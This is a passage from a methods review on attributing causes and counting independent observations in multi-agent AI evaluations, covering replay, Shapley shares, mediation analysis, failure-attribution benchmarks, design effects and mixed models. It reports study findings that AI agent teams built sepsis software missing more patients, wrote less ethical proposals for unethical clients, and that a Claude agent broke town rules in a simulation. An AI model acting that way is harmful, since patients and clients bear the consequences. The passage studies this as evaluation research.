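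The mixed world never occurs naturally, and calculating its outcome requires knowing how the same patient, with the same luck, would have responded to different care. Even experimental data are not enough to work this out without a further assumption. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the possible results of each step have a known order, and that better luck never leads to a result lower in that order. When they deliberately used a wrong order in a test with known answers, the estimates could be far off. For language models, it is hard to say what "the same luck" means once two conversations have diverged. An evaluator can estimate total effects without facing this problem, by averaging over many live continuations.

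A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), splits an effect between the agents and the state of the world. In one simulated case, a patient whose treatment failed would have had an 82% chance of recovery with a different treatment at the tenth step. About 37 of those percentage points came from what the AI and the clinician would have done afterwards, and 45 from the change in the patient's condition. Measuring each route alone and adding the results does not always give the total. For example, if a treatment works only with different follow-up care, changing either one alone achieves nothing, but changing both cures the patient. The method therefore measures the effect through the patient's condition with the agents' later actions already changed.

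### Dividing a joint effect between agents

Two agents can also cause a failure together. Suppose an evaluator replaces the models that run agents A and B, separately and together, and records how often the team fails, in percent:

| | B original | B replaced |
|---|---|---|
| A original | 10 | 30 |
| A replaced | 20 | 70 |

Replacing both A and B adds 60 points, but replacing only A adds 10 and replacing only B adds 20. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, divides the 60 points by averaging what each replacement adds over the two possible orders. Replacing A adds 10 points if it happens first and 40 if it happens second, while replacing B adds 20 if first and 50 if second.

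A's share = (10 + 40) / 2 = 25

B's share = (20 + 50) / 2 = 35

The shares always add up to the total, which makes them convenient to report. But replacing A never adds 25 points in this team. A's share is its separate effect of 10 points plus half of the 30-point interaction effect, and B's is 20 points plus the other half. A team with no interaction effect, whose failure rates were 10, 35, 45 and 70, would get the same shares. The difference matters if the company has replaced both agents and can restore only A, because the failure rate will fall by 40 points in the first team and by 25 in the second. With two agents, evaluators can easily publish all four rates.

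With ten agents there are 1,024 combinations, so evaluators usually sample some of the orders instead of running every combination. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this for the steps of a single agent's run, having the same model make a decision again and then continue from there. Testing one step at a time can mislead here in two ways. If a failure requires two separate mistakes, redoing either decision may prevent it, so each looks fully responsible. Redoing a harmless early step also reruns the later decision that caused the failure, so the early step seems to matter. Shah addresses the second problem by attributing the failure to the last step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome.

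In an artificial test where two of three steps caused the failure equally, the method gave those two 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about zero. All the tests with known answers used artificial models, so they show that the arithmetic works but don't show whether the method finds the right step in a real agent's run.

### Why teams built less safe software

*Aligning AI Teams* makes randomized changes to a team and tries to explain their effects. In the first of its two programming tasks, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. Each treatment cost $4,000, so no program could meet both goals. In the second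 task, agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and attract views, but the most-viewed articles were mostly misinformation.

A single coding agent did each task, and so did a team of one project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message each other. All the agents in a run used the same model, which was Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview. Each combination of model and arrangement had about 30 runs.

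The gap between a model's teams and its single agents on one task poorly predicts its gap on another. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 59 points lower for Mythos Preview's teams than for its single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some with unethical requests. Opus 4.1 teams of eleven or twelve wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single Opus 4.1 consultant, but most other models had smaller gaps.

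To test whether diffusion of responsibility explained the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any discovered that it was missing patients, and whether any tried to fix this. Mythos Preview's teams did each of these less often than its single agents.

The next step was a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate behavior, the mediator. The researchers first predicted each run's safety score from its model and team arrangement alone. They then added the three behaviors:

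score = model + arrangement + *t*·tested + *d*·discovered + *f*·fixed

If an arrangement improves safety by getting agents to test and fix the program, its own term should shrink once the equation includes those behaviors. On the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage over the team was 0.241 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.184 with testing in the equation, to 0.168 with discovery added, and to 0.039 with fixing. The table shows the advantage of each arrangement over the ordinary team, before and after adding all three behaviors:

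| Arrangement | Sepsis, before | Sepsis, after | News, before | News, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.039 | 0.124 | 0.104 |
| Team with group chat | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| Team with safety lead | 0.264 | 0.064 | 0.015 | −0.002 |
| Team with safety document | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Team with lead and document | 0.318 | 0.120 | 0.085 | 0.065 |

The sepsis figures pool 1,054 runs from five models that behaved quite differently. For Mythos Preview, adding the behaviors reduced the single agent's advantage from 0.595 to 0.122. For Sonnet 4.6, the single agent had almost no advantage to explain (0.009), and adding the behaviors turned it into a disadvantage of 0.123.

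### What mediation analysis has to assume

The "before" figures are causal effects, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements. The drop to the "after" figures is much weaker evidence, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody assigned the agents to test or fix anything. The drop measures the part of the effect that passes through these behaviors only if nothing else influences both the behaviors and the score.

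Suppose some runs begin with a careful plan and others with a careless one. Careful runs score 90 and always include an attempted fix, while careless runs score 50 and never do. The fixes don't affect the score. If 80% of single-agent runs and 20% of team runs are careful, single agents average 82 and teams 58. Adding "attempted a fix" to the equation would shrink that 24-point advantage to zero, even though fixing had no effect. Randomly assigning the arrangement doesn't prevent this, because the arrangement itself affects how often plans are careful.

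The analysis also assumes that the score doesn't influence the behaviors, which is doubtful for discovery. With the other terms held constant, runs in which an agent discovered harm scored 0.176 lower, presumably because there is more harm to discover when a program is bad.

The measurements also have to be accurate and unbiased. The model that labeled the transcripts had each run's final score before it began labeling. It had to support every positive answer with a quotation, but access to the score could still have biased its labels in borderline cases toward the expected pattern. Labeling the transcripts again without the scores would test for this.

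Finally, the equation gives an attempted fix the same value in every arrangement, but a coder responsible for one of eight modules may achieve less with a fix than an agent that controls the whole program.

The randomized interventions provide some of the evidence that the regression can't. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average sepsis score by 0.264 and brought testing, discovery and fixing back toward single-agent levels. Making every coder responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap, as we would expect if shared responsibility was the problem. The safety document, written by the manager, raised the score by 0.152 without more testing or discovery, and its advantage hardly shrank in the regression. So the regression doesn't explain away every improvement, and the document probably worked by making the coders more cautious.

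The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the three behaviors accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage and none of the reductions was statistically significant. The safety lead alone raised the average score by just 0.015. Diffuse responsibility may be the main problem in the other task but a minor one here.

A more direct test would assign the mediator. In half of the runs, for both teams and single agents, the harness could test the complete program on real patients and send the results to every agent. If the gap closed in those runs, a lack of testing would be a large part of its cause. If it didn't, the researchers could look at what agents do with bad results.

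### Naming the culprit from a log

Replays and randomized interventions take many runs, but when a system fails in use, developers often have only a single log. The easiest way to find the cause is then to have a model read the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure how well this works. The benchmark labels the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition is causal, but the three experts who wrote the labels judged it from the logs without rerunning anything, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Among the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

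Newer models are better at identifying which agent and step caused a failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On short logs, averaging nine steps, the models identified the correct agent 57% to 67% of the time and the correct step 43% to 52%. On longer logs, averaging 29 steps, the ranges were 57% to 82% for the agent and 25% to 39% for the step. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, had a model map how each step used information from earlier ones before deciding which agent and step were at fault. Over all 184 failures, this method identified the correct agent 72.3% of the time and the correct step 52.7%.

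The same method reached 85.4% and 80.3% on text logs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. The newer logs seem to be much easier, because a model given the whole log identified the right step in 68% to 72% of them, compared with 15% to 18% in the original benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the builders of Who&When Pro started with successful runs, inserted one error, and kept the runs that then failed. This gives the labels a firmer causal basis, but an inserted error may be easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in two of the benchmark's agent systems, a classifier that read each step in isolation found the error in 95% to 100% of runs.

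Always naming the last step is an even simpler shortcut that can earn a high score. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that it was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. In most of the failures, a customer-service agent gave up, and the labels marked the step where it gave up as the cause. Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for a step that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In the other 530, the agent could still have completed the task when it stopped.

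*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a diagnosis works instead of using labels. A model reads the log of a failed office task and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the state just before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the agent's original action five times. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the rate with the original, so the diagnosis gets no credit for successes that would have happened anyway.

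Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, although its lead over the others could be due to chance. Every model left the same five failures unrepaired. A repair can succeed without undoing the original mistake, since a later action can sometimes make up for it. The test also needs a shared definition of success. In a negotiation, replacing the seller's opening offer might rescue the seller's result but ruin the buyer's, and an evaluator can't determine from the log which outcome was the failure.

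## How many independent observations an experiment contains

To judge whether a difference between two models could be due to chance, we need to know the number of independent observations. This can be far smaller than the number of recorded choices. Suppose ten agents share a simulated town for a thousand rounds and each makes one choice per round. The log contains 10,000 choices, but they aren't independent, because an agent's choices tend to resemble each other and all ten agents react to the same events. If an early theft turns the whole town hostile, we can't use the thousands of hostile choices that follow to estimate how often towns turn hostile.

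### The design effect

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the *design effect*. For *n* agents in each world, it is

1 + (n − 1) × correlation

where the correlation is between two agents in the same world. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would carry the same information. For ten agents with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so they carry the information of 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents.

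When the outcomes of agents in the same world have a correlation of 0.5, adding more agents to that world hardly helps. A hundred agents provide as much information as 1.98 independent ones, and this equivalent never exceeds two, however many agents are added. Splitting the hundred into ten separate worlds of ten raises it to about 18. Weak correlations also matter when groups are large. With a correlation of only 0.05, 160 decisions provide as much information as about 18 independent ones.

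Kim (2022), in *Clustering standard errors at the "session" level*, illustrates the extreme case, where observations within a cluster have a correlation of 1. The means of five control and five treated observations differ by 0.08, which is not significant (p = 0.81). Copying each observation 50 times makes the same difference appear significant (p = 0.049). An agent that makes the same move in every round of a match produces data much like these copies.

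The correlation is the share of the variance that lies between worlds, so an evaluator needs several worlds of the same kind to estimate it. One world per model, as in the representative runs that Emergence AI published, isn't enough.

The design effect applies when whole worlds get different treatments. If agents in the same world get different treatments, whatever they share cancels out, which can make the comparison more precise. But the treated agents may then affect the untreated ones, which is called interference.

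### Who meets whom

Experimental economists have several ways to match people who play a game repeatedly:

| Protocol | Who meets whom | Smallest independent unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners | The same people play together throughout | The pair or group |
| Random rematching | Everyone gets a random partner from the session each round | The session |
| Perfect strangers | No two people meet twice | The session |
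| Turnpike | No one meets a person whom their own earlier partners could have influenced | The session |

A *session* is a group of people who take part at the same time. Under perfect-strangers matching, no two people meet twice, but people can still influence their future partners. If Ann cheats Bob, Bob may then cheat Carol, and Carol may be in a bad mood when she meets Ann. Turnpike matching prevents this by seating people in two rows and moving one row by one seat after each round. But people can still imitate what they see, so a habit can spread through the session.

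Many experimenters divide a session into smaller *matching groups* and rematch people only within their group. Sixteen people in four groups of four then provide four independent observations instead of one, as long as nothing else links the groups.

### Session effects

In *Session-effects in the laboratory*, Fréchette (2012) distinguishes two reasons why people in the same session may behave alike. *Static* session effects come from something that stays the same throughout the session, such as the person running it, while *dynamic* ones come from what happens during the session. In one game, players chose numbers from 1 to 7 and earned more if they were close to the group's median choice. In all 12 sessions, the median in the first round remained the median in every later round, so more rounds would have shown nothing new about which number a group settles on.

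Matching groups don't remove static effects, because all the groups in a session have the same experimenter. Having each person decide only once doesn't remove them either. Fischbacher and colleagues wrote of their 44 Zurich students that "all 44 decisions are independent observations", and Fréchette uses this as an example of overlooking static effects.

Small matching groups can also make dynamic effects stronger. Fréchette simulated players who choose between A and B according to what their past partners did. In the first round, 40% choose B. By the tenth round, B has died out in a very large population, but 2% choose it in sessions of 16 and 17% in groups of four, because chance events have more influence on what players learn in a small group. Dividing a session into smaller groups therefore produces more independent observations, but it can also change the behavior being observed.

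The simplest analysis uses one average per session. Fréchette gives an example with eight sessions, 16 people in each and ten decisions per person, for 1,280 observations. If all the decisions really are independent, a treatment effect must be only about 1.25 times as large to be significant in an analysis of session averages as in one that treats every decision as independent. If session averages vary as much as single decisions do, the effect must be over 15 times as large. But session averages vary that much only if everyone in a session behaves identically, and then the 1,280 decisions contain no more information than the eight averages.

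The number of sessions also limits how strong the evidence can be. A permutation test shuffles the labels "treated" and "control" among the sessions and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Eight sessions divide into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With six sessions it is 2/20, or 0.10. For *Project Deal*'s comparison of two all-Opus markets with two mixed ones, it is 2/6, or 0.33, so no difference in the number of deals, however large, could have been significant by this test.

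Economists don't agree on whether to adjust for sessions. Of the 124 papers that mentioned such adjustments in a leading journal over ten years, Kim counts 40 that adjusted for similarity within each participant's decisions and 34 within sessions. Kim warns that adjusting for sessions can make false positives more likely. In Kim's invented data, 24 people in four sessions each make ten choices, and the treatment has no real effect. The groups differ by 2.6 points, with a standard error of 1.3 if every choice counts as independent, 4.1 after adjusting for participants and 0.6 after adjusting for sessions. Adjusting for sessions makes this chance difference look highly significant because the session averages happened to be close together.

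This is mainly a warning about having only four sessions. A standard error based on four averages is very unreliable, and an ordinary t-test on those averages would not have found a significant difference. Kim also accepts adjusting for sessions when researchers mainly want to study the interaction within them, as evaluators usually do when they put agents together.

### Partners and strangers

How participants are matched can also be the treatment. People often contribute to a shared fund at first and then stop as the game goes on. *Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988) tested two explanations. According to the *strategies* hypothesis, selfish people contribute early to encourage others to contribute, and stop when the end is near. According to the *learning* hypothesis, people need time to work out that giving nothing pays best.

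Comparing partners with strangers tests the first explanation. Partners stay in the same group and can benefit from a good reputation, while strangers change groups each round and have little reason to build one. If both care equally about fairness, any extra contributions from partners should be strategic. A surprise restart tests the second explanation, since people who have learned that giving nothing pays best should keep giving nothing after it.

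Strangers contributed more than partners, the opposite of what the strategies hypothesis predicts. Contributions also recovered after the restart, which simple learning can't explain.

Later experiments had different results. Rachel Croson's replication, *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), found results compatible with strategies but not with simple learning. Keser and van Winden, in *Conditional Cooperation and Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, found that partners contributed significantly more from the first round. In *Partners versus Strangers* (2008), Andreoni and Croson report that their own two experiments differed on whether partners or strangers contributed more, but that a restart had a larger effect on partners in both.

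The difference between partners and strangers does not isolate the effect of reputation-building. Partners can also learn each other's habits and reward or punish each other for past behavior. Strangers in a small session may well meet again, which gives them some reason to care about their reputation.

### Five small models with shuffled partners

Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, had people play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a fixed partner or a new one each round. In October 2026, Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared these results with those of five small open models. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Most of the models did not follow this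 pattern:

- Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions.
- Gemma 7B fell only from 93% to 88%.
- Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both.
- Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with shuffled partners.
- Phi Mini MoE rose from 28% to 50% with shuffled partners.

Gao and Raffo conclude that telling a model about its partners isn't enough to reproduce the effect those partners have on people. The results are consistent with this, but each model played only one 100-round trial per condition, so the five models' 1,000 decisions come from ten runs. Gemma's 5-point drop could be chance even if all its rounds were independent. Phi's 22-point rise would be significant if its rounds were independent, but a single early betrayal can affect every later round, and one run per condition isn't enough to measure how much this happens.

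The human sample is larger, but it also contains fewer independent observations than people. The 92 people with fixed partners form 46 independent pairs. The 96 people with shuffled partners were linked through the partners they shared, so they provide only as many independent observations as there were separate groups.

The models' shuffled condition also changed other things besides the partner. Gao and Raffo told the agent that its opponent would change, removed the history of earlier rounds from its prompt and gave it an opponent without memory. Human players could still see what happened in the previous round after their partner changed, so they had something to react to that the models lacked.

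Qwen's perfect record may reflect a bias toward the first option rather than cooperation, because the prompt listed "Blue" first and always made it the cooperative choice. Swapping the colors in half the runs would test this.

### What carries over to models

Evaluators can avoid some of the problems economists face. They can keep matches unconnected by wiping agents' memories between them, without needing a turnpike matching scheme. They can also run hundreds of separate worlds instead of eight sessions, and randomize the order of the runs, the seats and the answer options.

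Evaluators can also improve on Andreoni's restart. People can't unlearn what they learned in the first game, but an evaluator can copy an agent at the end of a game and restart one copy with its memory and another without it. If contributions declined because of what the agent learned during the game, only the copy without its memory should go back to contributing as much as it did at the start.

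Hosted models can introduce static effects that are both large and easy to miss, which Fréchette found hard to think of in the laboratory. A company may update a model halfway through a study without changing its name, as may have happened with DeepSeek-V3 in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. If an evaluator runs one condition before the update and the other after it, more repeats will not separate the update's effect from the treatment's. Running the conditions in random order spreads the effect of any update across both, and saving the model identifier and time of each run lets the evaluator check for an update later.

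Running a thousand copies of Claude Opus 4.6 gives a precise idea of how that model behaves, but very little idea of how other models do. This also differs from recruiting a thousand students, which gives some idea of how students in general behave.

### Models as fixed or random effects

Statisticians treat a factor as fixed or random depending on the question. If the question is about the particular models tested, models are a *fixed effect*, and enough runs can make the answer as precise as needed. If the tested models stand for a larger population, such as all of a developer's models, including future ones, they are a *random effect*, and the uncertainty depends mainly on how many models were tested.

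Extra runs can't make up for having too few models, just as they can't make up for having too few wordings of a persona. Suppose a developer has four models, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between models and 20 between runs of the same model. The standard error of the developer's average is 7.6 points with 100 runs per model and 7.5 points with 10,000.

All four Claude models in Affonso's frontier group ranked above the other five models. If the developer made no difference, this would happen only once in 126 times. The result is reasonable evidence about these nine models but weaker evidence about Anthropic's next model, because the four Claude models were probably trained in similar ways and a change in training could affect all their successors. Cooperation collapsed from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, which is a good reason not to assume that a developer's models will stay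 alike.

When agents interact, two results can be correlated because they have the same actor, the same partner or the same match. A *mixed model*, which contains both fixed and random effects, can account for all of these:

outcome = mean + treatment + actor + partner + pair + match + error

The treatment, such as a new rule, is a fixed effect, and the actor, partner, pair and match terms are random effects. The actor and partner terms are *crossed*, meaning that each actor meets many partners and each partner meets many actors. If the treatment's effect varies between models, the equation also needs a random term for that variation, or it will understate the uncertainty about how a new model would respond.

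Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether reasoning makes models more cooperative, and has three reasoning models and three ordinary ones play 1,000 matches each. An analysis that adjusts only for matches would give a tiny standard error, although the comparison is really three models against three. A mixed-effects model accounts for this, but six AI models are too few to estimate the variation between them well. The evaluator may do better to treat the six as fixed and make no claim about reasoning models in general. Running the same models with reasoning switched on and off would be a better experiment.

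### Why more tasks do not always help

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied a mixed model to 29,923 attempts at tasks on a public leaderboard. The data cover 54 models, 13 harnesses and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, including web browsing, programming and airline customer service. Each result is a success or a failure. The table shows how much of the variance each source explains, on an underlying scale without limits:

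| Source of variance | Share (%) | Can it change the ranking of models? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 29.9 | No |
| Task | 29.7 | No |
| Harness, alone or combined with benchmark or task | 12.6 | No |
| Model | 3.2 | This is what the ranking should measure |
| Model and task | 4.0 | Yes, but more tasks average it out |
| Model and benchmark | 1.5 | Yes, but more benchmarks average it out |
| Model and harness | 0.8 | Yes, but more harnesses average it out |
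| Model, harness and benchmark | 1.6 | Yes, but more of either average it out |
| Everything else, including chance | 16.8 | Yes, but more runs average it out |

The choice of model can still matter despite the model's 3.2%. A hard task lowers all the models' scores without changing their order, provided they all attempt the same tasks in the same harnesses. Variance that favors some models over others can change the ranking.

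Hardy and colleagues define the *reliability* of a ranking as the share of the differences between models' scores that would persist across other benchmarks, harnesses and tasks like these. For *b* benchmarks with *t* tasks each, and *h* harnesses, it is

M / (M + MB/b + MH/h + MBH/(b·h) + MT/(b·t) + E/(b·t·h))

Here M is the variance due to the model, and MB, MH, MBH and MT are its combinations with benchmark, harness, both and task. E is everything else. Putting the shares from the table into the formula gives these results:

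| Benchmarks | Tasks in each | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 1 | 126 | 0.44 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.45 |
| 9 | 14 | 1 | 126 | 0.71 |
| 9 | Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.74 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 126 | 0.79 |

Adding tasks reduces only the last two terms of the formula, which are already small with 126 tasks. Spreading the same number of runs over nine benchmarks helps far more than adding unlimited tasks to one. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

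The benefit of a second harness is the least certain figure in the table. Eleven of the 13 harnesses appeared in only one benchmark, so the data provide little evidence about how models and harnesses combine in general. The results also depend on which models are on the leaderboard, because similar models are harder to rank.

Reliability also depends on what is being ranked. Within single benchmarks, it was between 0.94 and 0.99 for combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. The lowest figure came from Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, where even unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. A researcher could not rely on that benchmark's ranking to choose between models, although a company could rely on its ranking of model-harness combinations to choose between finished products.

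These agents mostly worked alone, but partners can play the same role as harnesses. If pair effects are large, a ranking based on two partners will be unreliable no matter how many matches each pair plays.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator can afford 240 runs per model and wants to estimate how often each model cooperates. Its rate varies between partners with a standard deviation of 10 points, between wordings of the prompt by another 10, and between repeats of the same combination by 20. If every partner meets every wording, the standard error of a model's average is

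√(10²/partners + 10²/wordings + 20²/runs)

| Partners | Wordings | Repeats of each combination | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 120 | 12.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 40 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 20 | 1 | 3.9 |

All five designs use the same number of runs, but the last is three times as precise as the first. This comparison assumes that the partners and wordings are samples from a larger set. If a company will use only one prompt, it should test that prompt and use the freed runs to test more partners.

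Running each pairing once, as in Affonso's frontier group, is an efficient way to estimate a model's average but gives little information about any particular pairing. An evaluator interested in certain pairings should repeat those and run the others once.

New wordings also take time to write and check. If a new wording costs as much as *c* runs, the most efficient number of runs per wording is

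√c × (standard deviation between runs / standard deviation between wordings)

With a cost of nine runs and the standard deviations above, this is 3 × (20/10) = 6. The evaluator can roughly estimate the standard deviations with a small pilot before spending most of the budget.

Giving every model the same partners and wordings helps when comparing them, because a generally difficult partner or confusing prompt then affects every model's score. The number of models to include depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two models should use all the available runs on those two. A study of whether a persona makes models in general more aggressive should test many models, with fewer runs each.

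In long simulations, the evaluator also has to choose between running more worlds and running longer ones. A total of 150 simulated days can be divided into ten worlds of 15 days or 30 worlds of five. The shorter worlds provide three times as many independent observations, but some behavior takes time to appear. In Emergence World's mixed town, the Claude agent Kade broke no rules until the tenth day.
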